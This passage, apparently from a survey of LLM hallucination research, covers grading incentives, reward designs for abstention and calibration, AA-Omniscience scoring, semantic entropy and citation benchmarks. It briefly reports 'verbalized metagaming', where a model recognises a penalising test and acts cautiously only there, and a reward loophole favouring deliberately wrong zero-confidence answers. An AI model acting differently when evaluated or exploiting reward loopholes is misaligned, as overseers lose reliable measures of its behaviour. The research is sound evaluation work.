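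Exams for people, including several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used such penalties. Earlier hallucination tests have also penalised mistakes, but most didn't tell the model how large the penalty was. Kalai and colleagues think this matters because a model can't adjust its caution to a threshold it isn't given. With a stated threshold, a single model could be the best at every level of caution. Testers could check this by giving it the same questions with different thresholds and comparing how often it answers and how often it is wrong.

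A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess but doesn't help the model identify which of its answers are guesses. The internal signals found in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma mostly track whether a name is familiar, so a model could still be confidently wrong about a famous person. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

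### Test scores and training rewards

A benchmark score affects a model only if developers respond to it, for instance by choosing the training method or model version that scores best. By contrast, a reward in reinforcement learning adjusts the network directly.

Kalai and colleagues examined how benchmarks are graded and proved that someone who wants the highest score under right-or-wrong grading should never abstain. The proof is trivial, as they say, and they did not train a model under different grading rules.

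The same argument applies to training when the reward has the same form as the grade, as is common for reasoning models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model tries problems with known answers, and software gives each response a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is not. Suppose a model attempts one problem eight times, says "I don't know" six times, gives one wrong answer and gives one right answer. Only the right answer earns a reward, so training makes attempts like it more likely and abstentions less likely. If the model had given no right answer, all eight responses would have scored 0 and provided no training signal to a method that compares responses to the same problem. So the loss of caution has to come from problems the model sometimes solves, and then spread to those it can't.

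Experiments are needed to show whether it does spread, and how far. Even a clear result would not test another part of Kalai and colleagues' claim, that leaderboards influence how developers reward models. Developers may use right-or-wrong rewards simply because they are easy to compute and work well in mathematics. If so, changing the benchmarks would have less effect than the researchers hope.

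The cause of o3's behaviour is also uncertain. OpenAI says it trained the o-series with large-scale reinforcement learning, but the card doesn't describe the rewards. The series includes o1, which abstained far more often than o3, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain the difference. The difference could come from a change in the rewards, the mix of problems or the amount of training.

### Refusing impossible mathematics

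Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of the reward directly. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. All the problems had answers, so this reply never earned a reward.

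They then tested the models on problems with no definite answer. In one, someone writes a run of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem said that the numbers start at 1. The test version left this out, so the erased number could have many values. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That answer fits the problem, but so does erasing 7 from the numbers 1 to 69.

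Refusals fell in all four models. The instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Even before training, the models refused few such problems, so the ability they lost was already limited.

Shi and colleagues repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. For these, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table compares the two training runs. AMC is an American mathematics competition.

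| Model | Refused unanswerable word problems | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Solved AMC problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |

Three of the models learned to refuse, and the fourth did once 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on the four larger sets of answerable problems mostly fell by 5 points or less. The AMC set has only 40 problems, so an 8-point loss there is about three problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, the average accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B fell from about 55% to 45%.

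Some of the lost accuracy may come from faulty training data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and found that 13% did not meet their standard for a valid unanswerable problem. If some of those still had answers, training rewarded the model for refusing problems it could have solved.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, but this goes beyond their evidence. They reward "I don't know" only when the question is defective. When a problem has an answer that the model can't find, guessing still earns at least as much reward as admitting ignorance. The unanswerable factual questions are similar, such as where all the aliens are located, which nobody knows. The question of Kalai's birthday does have an answer, and the study does not show whether this training would make a model decline it. The researchers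 also did not report how often the trained models refused ordinary factual questions that have answers, so some of the 99% could be indiscriminate refusal.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a wider test with more mixed results, draws over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and some leave out a necessary detail. For example, a user says that a vet prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone for a dog and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. Asking for the weight or explaining what is missing counts as abstaining. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

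Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average. They also abstained less on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training targets. They often invented information that was missing from the questions, and they expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers.

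This comparison provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, because both models learned to reason by imitating worked solutions from other models. More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question, but made it worse when the question left out necessary context. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then reduced abstention overall in both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions.

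In Becker and colleagues' test, by contrast, OLMo 3 7B refused slightly more requests for biographies after this stage than before it. The two tests are quite different, since a request for an obscure person's biography can in principle be answered, while a question about the dose for a dog of unknown weight can't. Developers also mix other data into this stage. Right-or-wrong rewards can clearly reduce abstention, but they don't do so in every training run.

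Longer reasoning did not improve abstention either. The researchers cut off s1.1's reasoning at different lengths, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With longer reasoning, the model was more accurate but abstained less often on unanswerable word problems. Results for o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed. Larger models were not reliably better at abstaining than small ones.

A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models do so, with little increase in needless abstention. It worked better than Ivgi and colleagues' instruction to list only facts the model was sure of, perhaps because the prompt described particular faults to look for. All these results depend on a small judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with human labels on about 88% of a sample. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

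*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but don't indicate this in their answers. If this is typical, the main fault is in how training teaches a model to respond when it is uncertain, and a better reward might correct it.

### Rewarding an honest percentage

A reward can also depend on how confident the model claims to be. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and trained it with the reward

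$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1. A wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns 0. Damani and colleagues call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

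If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its average reward is

$$E[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when $q=p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with the chance of being right, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns −0.80 on average if the model states 100% confidence and 0.01 if it states 10%.

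This doesn't work with every measure of calibration. Suppose the penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, as in pre-training. A model that had a 50% chance of being right and reported 50% confidence would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could score 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this loophole to the logarithmic penalty having no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

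Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If the average stated confidence in a group is 90% and 60% of the answers are right, the gap is 0.30.

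| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

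With the right-or-wrong reward, the calibration error in both settings equalled the model's error rate, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both results would be expected if the model reported about 100% confidence every time. According to the paper's summary, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but calibration error rose only on the other tests. On HotpotQA itself, it fell from 0.53 to 0.37, mainly because the model gave more right answers.

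RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Most of the improvement came from the reward, and part came from instructing the model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence. The same instruction reduced the error of the model trained with the ordinary reward only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped this reasoning, its error was still only 0.09 and its responses were less than half as long.

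In a second experiment on mathematics problems, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty before RLCR. This improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. They suspect that the fine-tuning erased some of what the model had learned.

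The calibration gap of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large enough to mislead someone who relies on the stated confidence, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. RLCR also does not train a model to abstain. The model always answers, so the user or the software has to decide what to do with an answer given at 10% confidence. For example, a program could apply Kalai and colleagues' threshold without changing the model by hiding every answer below 75% confidence.

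Giving a model a fixed reward for "I don't know" is simpler but harder to get right. Suppose the reward for abstaining is 0.3. Early in training, when the model solves 20% of the problems, it can raise its reward by abstaining on everything, and it may never learn to solve more. Later, when it solves most of them, 0.3 may be too little to stop it guessing on the rest. *UCPO*, a 2026 method, addresses both failures by comparing abstentions only with other abstentions and definite answers only with other definite answers. It also adjusts the reward for uncertainty during training according to the model's progress and the difficulty of each problem. *UCPO* reports better calibration in mathematics and general tasks.

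### Reasoning models since o3

Reasoning models as a class do not invent more than other models. In the PersonQA results from early 2025, o1 invented answers less often than both non-reasoning models, while o3 did so more often. In another test, which counts unsupported statements in summaries of about 1,000 documents, o3-mini with high reasoning effort had a rate of 0.8%, against 1.5% for GPT-4o and 1.2% for GPT-4.5. The document being summarized contains all the facts the model needs, so the model has less to guess.

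OpenAI's later tests use prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and a grading model with web access checks the answers. Aigazine reports these results from the GPT-5.2 system card:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

These rates are not comparable with o3's 33%, because OpenAI used PersonQA to provoke hallucinations and most everyday requests are easier. But GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5, so progress was uneven.

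By September 2026, OpenAI was also tracking "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning considers how someone will grade or reward it (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Such a model could abstain when it recognises a test that penalises mistakes but guess elsewhere, so a low hallucination rate on that test might not carry over to ordinary use.

A strong reasoning model can abstain often, as some of Anthropic's models do. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. One test used questions in 12 languages about Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. Mythos Preview replied that it was unsure on 55.2% of the questions and got 12.1% wrong, the lowest error rate of the models compared. It also rejected false premises in 80% of cases, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6.

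This caution did not increase steadily in later models. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, came first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, but *Behold Mythos!* reports that it ranked only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it couldn't give the right one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same change that OpenAI saw between o1 and o3. On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, slightly under half of the extra answers were right.

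## Measuring hallucination with AA-Omniscience and semantic entropy

AA-Omniscience measures knowledge and guessing separately, which is why Claude Fable 5 could rank first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding wrong answers. Both measurements require an answer key, which a chatbot doesn't have when it replies to a user. Semantic entropy, a method from the University of Oxford, is designed to work without one. It samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they differ in meaning.

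### Obscure facts from six professions

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The original 6,000 questions covered 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of US wages.

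An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications and revised or removed unsuitable ones. For example, "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" only makes sense to someone who has the source open, so the agent changed it to ask which JavaScript error type results from using the delete operator on super.prop. It removed a question about when Python's documentation was last edited.

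Jackson and colleagues also tried each question on models from several leading developers and used the results to keep the test hard. Error rates on AA-Omniscience are therefore much higher than they would be for everyday questions.

In AA-Omniscience, models answer from memory, without documents or web search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and says that declining is better than answering wrongly. It does not state the size of the penalty for a mistake, which Kalai and colleagues think a prompt should include.

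A second model then compares each answer with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, which requires an answer in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain of the value, the grade is "not attempted".

### Three scores from the same answers

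Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The three main scores are

$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Jackson and colleagues call the net score the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate is the proportion of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right, which also include those it declined or answered partially.

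The table shows these scores for two invented models that each answer 100 questions.

| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Declined | 10 | 65 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 30% |
| Net score | 30 | 25 |
| Hallucination rate | 75% | 7% |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 33% | 14% |

The bold model gives twice as many correct answers and has a slightly better net score, but its hallucination rate is more than ten times as high. The last row, which is not one of the test's three scores, is the relevant figure for someone who has just received an answer. A hallucination rate of 75% does not mean that three-quarters of the bold model's answers are wrong.

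The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in the scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed. If the penalty were more than 1.2 points, the cautious model would score higher than the bold one. At 3 points, the cautious model would score 15 and the bold model −30. Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

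A model can also improve its scores by being vague. Answering "25" instead of "28.0" avoids the penalty in the net score and lowers the hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original results. Even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

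When the benchmark launched, only three models had a net score above 0, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, at 4.8. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions and Haiku about 22. Their net scores would be about −10 and −6, so Haiku scored higher even though it answered fewer than half as many questions correctly.

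Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), also reports that no model led in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

### The October 2026 revision

Models improved quickly on the original questions, and in October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions and covers the same number of topics as the first. The company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published with the first version. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash.

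Most models score lower on version 1.1 because it no longer includes the easy questions, so a drop between versions does not mean that a model got worse. Changing the grader can also change scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly when it upgraded the graders for its wider index of model ability in August 2026.

The company published a new sample of questions with the revision. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. The public questions were new, so this mainly shows that they are a fair sample of the test. If a developer later trains on them, its models should score higher on the public questions than on the private ones.

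### A high score with a high hallucination rate

In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting had the best net score (67) and accuracy (79%) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, had the third-lowest, at 8%.

Fable's hallucination rate follows from its accuracy and its net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable got 79% of questions right and had a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% wrongly. Those wrong answers are among the 21% it did not get right, which makes its hallucination rate 12 out of 21, or 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Across that range, when the most knowledgeable model on the list did not get a question right, it usually gave a wrong answer.

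By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 4% means that it gave at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, whatever its accuracy, and LFM3-1.7B's rate of 8% means that it gave at most about 8. Both therefore made fewer mistakes than Fable.

But the hallucination rate doesn't measure how many questions a model can answer. The rate would be about 8% for a model that got 5 questions right, got 8 wrong and declined 87, and also for one that got 75 right, got 2 wrong and declined 23. LFM3-1.7B is probably much closer to the first, since a network with 1.7 billion parameters can't store many obscure professional facts. Its low rate would then come from declining often. It may still be a good choice for software that looks up whatever the model declines to answer.

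The hallucination rate can even rise when a model learns something. Suppose Fable answered 79 questions correctly and 12 incorrectly, declined 9, and then learned the answer to one of the 9. It would still make 12 mistakes, but its rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%).

This quirk also affects the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. In the example, the extra right answer would lower the model's total from these two parts from 10.04 points to 10.00. The effect is tiny, and unlike right-or-wrong grading, the index gives developers a reason to avoid wrong answers. The net score doesn't have this flaw because every additional right answer raises it.

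### Ten answers to one question

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) presents a method designed to detect confabulations, which it defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random choices made during sampling. In one example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

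The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread among them.

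If $P(C_i\mid x)$ is the probability of group $C_i$ for question $x$, the semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE}(x)=-\sum_i P(C_i\mid x)\,\log P(C_i\mid x)$$

Token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. For these models, Farquhar and colleagues use a simpler version of semantic entropy, in which a group's probability is its share of the sampled answers. It worked about as well as the version that uses token probabilities.

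Suppose ten answers fall into three meanings, with five, three and two answers. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5+0.3\ln 0.3+0.2\ln 0.2)\approx 0.35+0.36+0.32=1.03$$

Semantic entropy is measured in nats here because it is calculated with natural logarithms. For ten answers, it ranges from 0 if they all agree to $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, if they all differ. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would have an entropy of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, the maximum for three answers.

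Grouping by meaning matters because a model can word one answer in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three different texts, so an entropy calculated from the texts would indicate uncertainty even though the answer is the same. Farquhar and colleagues call this simpler measure naive entropy.

### How well it detects wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, Google searches and simple mathematics. For each question, they generated one further answer at a low temperature and had GPT-4 judge whether it was right. They measured how well semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones.

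| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1, so 0.790 is useful but far from reliable. Someone also has to choose an entropy threshold above which the system should decline to answer, and a strict threshold will block some correct answers.

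The average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. The trained classifier did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets. H-neuron classifiers had the same weakness, falling close to chance on unfamiliar subjects. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, which is an advantage for questions unlike any developers have collected.

The method also works on longer texts, with extra steps. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer, then answered each question three more times. A claim's score was the average entropy over its six questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

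The model's answers thus contained information about its uncertainty that it did not report when asked. This agrees with the evidence that models often answer even when their internal signals indicate that they lack the knowledge. However, all the models in the study are now old, and the researchers noted that asking the model directly worked better as models got larger, so the advantage of semantic entropy may be smaller today.

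### Costs and blind spots

Semantic entropy multiplies the compute needed for an answer, because the software has to generate ten extra answers and compare their meanings. It groups answers that mean the same thing, checking each new answer against one member of every existing group, in both directions. Ten answers that agree need 18 checks, and ten that all differ need up to 90. The biography test needed 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the 150 claims. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before each answer, so ten samples can take a lot of compute even for a short question.

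A more serious problem is that semantic entropy can't detect errors the model repeats consistently. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a fact it reliably gets right. This can happen when the training data contains a common misconception, or when a model strongly associates a famous person with the wrong fact. Semantic entropy would not detect Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy's paper if the model named the same paper every time. AA-Omniscience would count the answer as wrong because its answer key is independent of the model.

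Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to detect confabulations. Their test also included consistent errors, which the method can't detect, so they regard their results as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. But users want protection from every kind of wrong answer, so the AUROC for all errors is more relevant in practice.

Semantic entropy can also be high when the model is right. Asked to name one of Jupiter's moons, a model could give ten different correct answers and score 2.30. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate epistemic uncertainty from harmless variety like this. The software can also fail to group answers that should go together. When they asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The software put these into different groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

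Refusals need special treatment because ten replies of "I don't know" all mean the same thing, so the formula would give them an entropy of 0, as if the model were certain of a fact. In the biography test, the researchers therefore assigned the maximum uncertainty when more than half of the answers contained words such as "unknown" or "unclear".

Later methods try to compare answers better. The BSkyB example shows how hard it is to put every answer into exactly one group. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* instead uses soft communities, in which an answer can belong partly to several groups. Its measure draws on Rényi entropies, a family that includes ordinary entropy and whose members differ in how much weight they give to the most common group.

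*SelfCheck-Eval* includes a cheaper check based on word frequencies. It pools the sampled answers with the answer under test and estimates the probability of each token $t$ as

$$\hat p(t)=\frac{\text{count}(t)+1}{N+|V|}$$

where $N$ is the total number of tokens and $|V|$ is the number of different ones. Suppose there are 200 tokens, 50 of them different. A name that appears ten times gets a probability of 11/250, or 4.4%, while one that appears only in the answer under test gets 2/250, or 0.8%. The method also pools the probabilities of words with very similar meanings. Rare words then point to content that the other samples do not support.

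This avoids the many comparisons of meaning, but word counts can miss a small change that reverses a sentence's meaning, such as an added "not". Neither change helps detect consistent errors, because when a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, there is no disagreement to measure.

### HalluHard, a test of longer conversations

Short questions cover only part of what people ask chatbots to do. For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) collected 950 opening questions for conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. To limit costs, they tested the models on 500 questions, 100 from each of the first three subjects and all 200 about programming. A second language model played the user and wrote two follow-up questions, so the model under test gave three replies. Each question included an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

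For the first three subjects, the hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims whose cited source doesn't exist, doesn't match its description, or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the test includes time-sensitive knowledge. The paper says the answers should not change over time, so the claim counts as a hallucination.

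Programming answers rarely cite sources, so their hallucination rate is the share of responses that contain at least one invented package, import, function or function argument.

GPT-5 mini judged the claims after searching the web and reading the cited sources, including PDFs. To check its judgements, two people spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten responses. Its judgements matched theirs 97% of the time on whether the source was right and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other about 93% of the time on both questions, so even careful readers find it hard to decide whether a source supports a claim.

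The table gives hallucination rates for some of the models.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
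| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1% | 92.9% | 95.7% | 62.5% | 79.5% |

Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average failure rate of the 17 configurations, at nearly a third of its claims. All of these models now have successors, so the figures do not describe the best current models.

Web search helped most with research and medical questions. It nearly eliminated false references, but many claims still went beyond what their sources supported, including 30% of Opus 4.5's claims on research questions and 52% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. Opus 4.5 did slightly worse at programming with search.

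Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again in later replies. Hallucination rates rose during conversations that required citations but fell during programming conversations. The researchers think they fell because programming conversations start with a broad request and then narrow to one function or bug, which leaves less room for invention.

More reasoning had mixed effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort. The number of different sources it cited rose from 647 without reasoning to 920 with high effort, and each additional detail could be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning and ordinary models had similar average rates, 76.8% and 75.8%.

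Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure real artworks and papers and others about invented ones. Models declined to answer more often when the item was invented. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess, whereas an invented one leaves none. This matches the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma that a familiar name can suppress a refusal even when the model hasn't learned the fact.

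### Vectara's test of summaries

Another kind of test gives the model all the facts it needs. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, gives models more than 7,700 articles to summarise. The topics include law, medicine, sport and technology, and some articles are as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara tells the model to use only information in the article and to keep the summary to at most a fifth of the article's length.

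Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of completed summaries that score below 0.5. Vectara leaves refusals out of the rate and separately reports how many articles each model summarised. A true statement can count as a hallucination if the article does not support it.

When Vectara introduced this version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Models hallucinated more on long and technical articles than on short and simple ones. The results suggest that a model that is good at other tasks may not summarize faithfully, although the ranking depends on how well the detector distinguishes reasonable inferences from inventions.

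The 0.8% rate for o3-mini with high reasoning effort came from the first version of this test, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which used shorter documents. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) then introduced FaithJudge, a language-model judge that uses examples of hallucinations labelled by people, to address limitations in existing detectors. FaithJudge also covers question answering and converting data into text.

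The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports FaithJudge hallucination rates of 12.5% for the same o3-mini setting and 11.9% for GPT-4.5. On the first leaderboard, o3-mini had a lower rate than GPT-4.5. Changing the judge and the mix of tasks therefore multiplied o3-mini's rate by more than 15 and reversed the order of the two models.

### Why the rates can't be compared

All of these tests report a "hallucination rate", but they count different things.

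| Test | What counts as a hallucination | Out of what | Effect of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | A wrong short answer | Questions the model did not get right | Lowers the rate |
| HalluHard, cited claims | A claim with a false or unsupportive source | Checkable claims | Leaves nothing to count |
| HalluHard, programming | A response with any invented code element | All responses | Avoids an error |
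| Vectara | A summary that fails the detector | Completed summaries | Left out |

The choice of denominator can greatly change the hallucination rate for the same answers. On PersonQA, o3 answered 59% of questions correctly and hallucinated on 33%, apparently as a share of all questions. AA-Omniscience's formula would divide that 33% by the 41% of questions o3 did not answer correctly, giving a rate of 80%. For o1, the two rates would be 16% and 30%.

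The hallucination rate reported for the same text also depends on whether a test counts unsupported claims or summaries that contain them. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, and the errors are independent, a summary with 12 claims has an 11% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

Hallucination rates depend heavily on the questions asked, even when the definitions are similar. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* compares seven models, including GPT-5 and o3, without web access. Their rates ranged from 0.8% to 5.9% on the part of LongFact that asks about concepts, and from 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore, which asks for biographies. According to Fan and colleagues, the GPT-5 family's rate on LongFact is as low as about 1% because its topics are well documented online. On HalluHard, GPT-5's rate was above 60% with or without reasoning.

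One test's hallucination rate can't be converted into another's by a formula, because the models rank in a different order on each test. In AA-Omniscience's original results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26%, while GPT-5's was 81%. On HalluHard, Haiku's rate was 79.5%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5 without reasoning and 64.8% with it. The settings were not identical, but the difference in task is a likely reason for the reversal. AA-Omniscience gave Haiku credit for declining questions about facts it didn't know, while HalluHard required it to write detailed answers with sources and then checked them.

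## Invented references from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1

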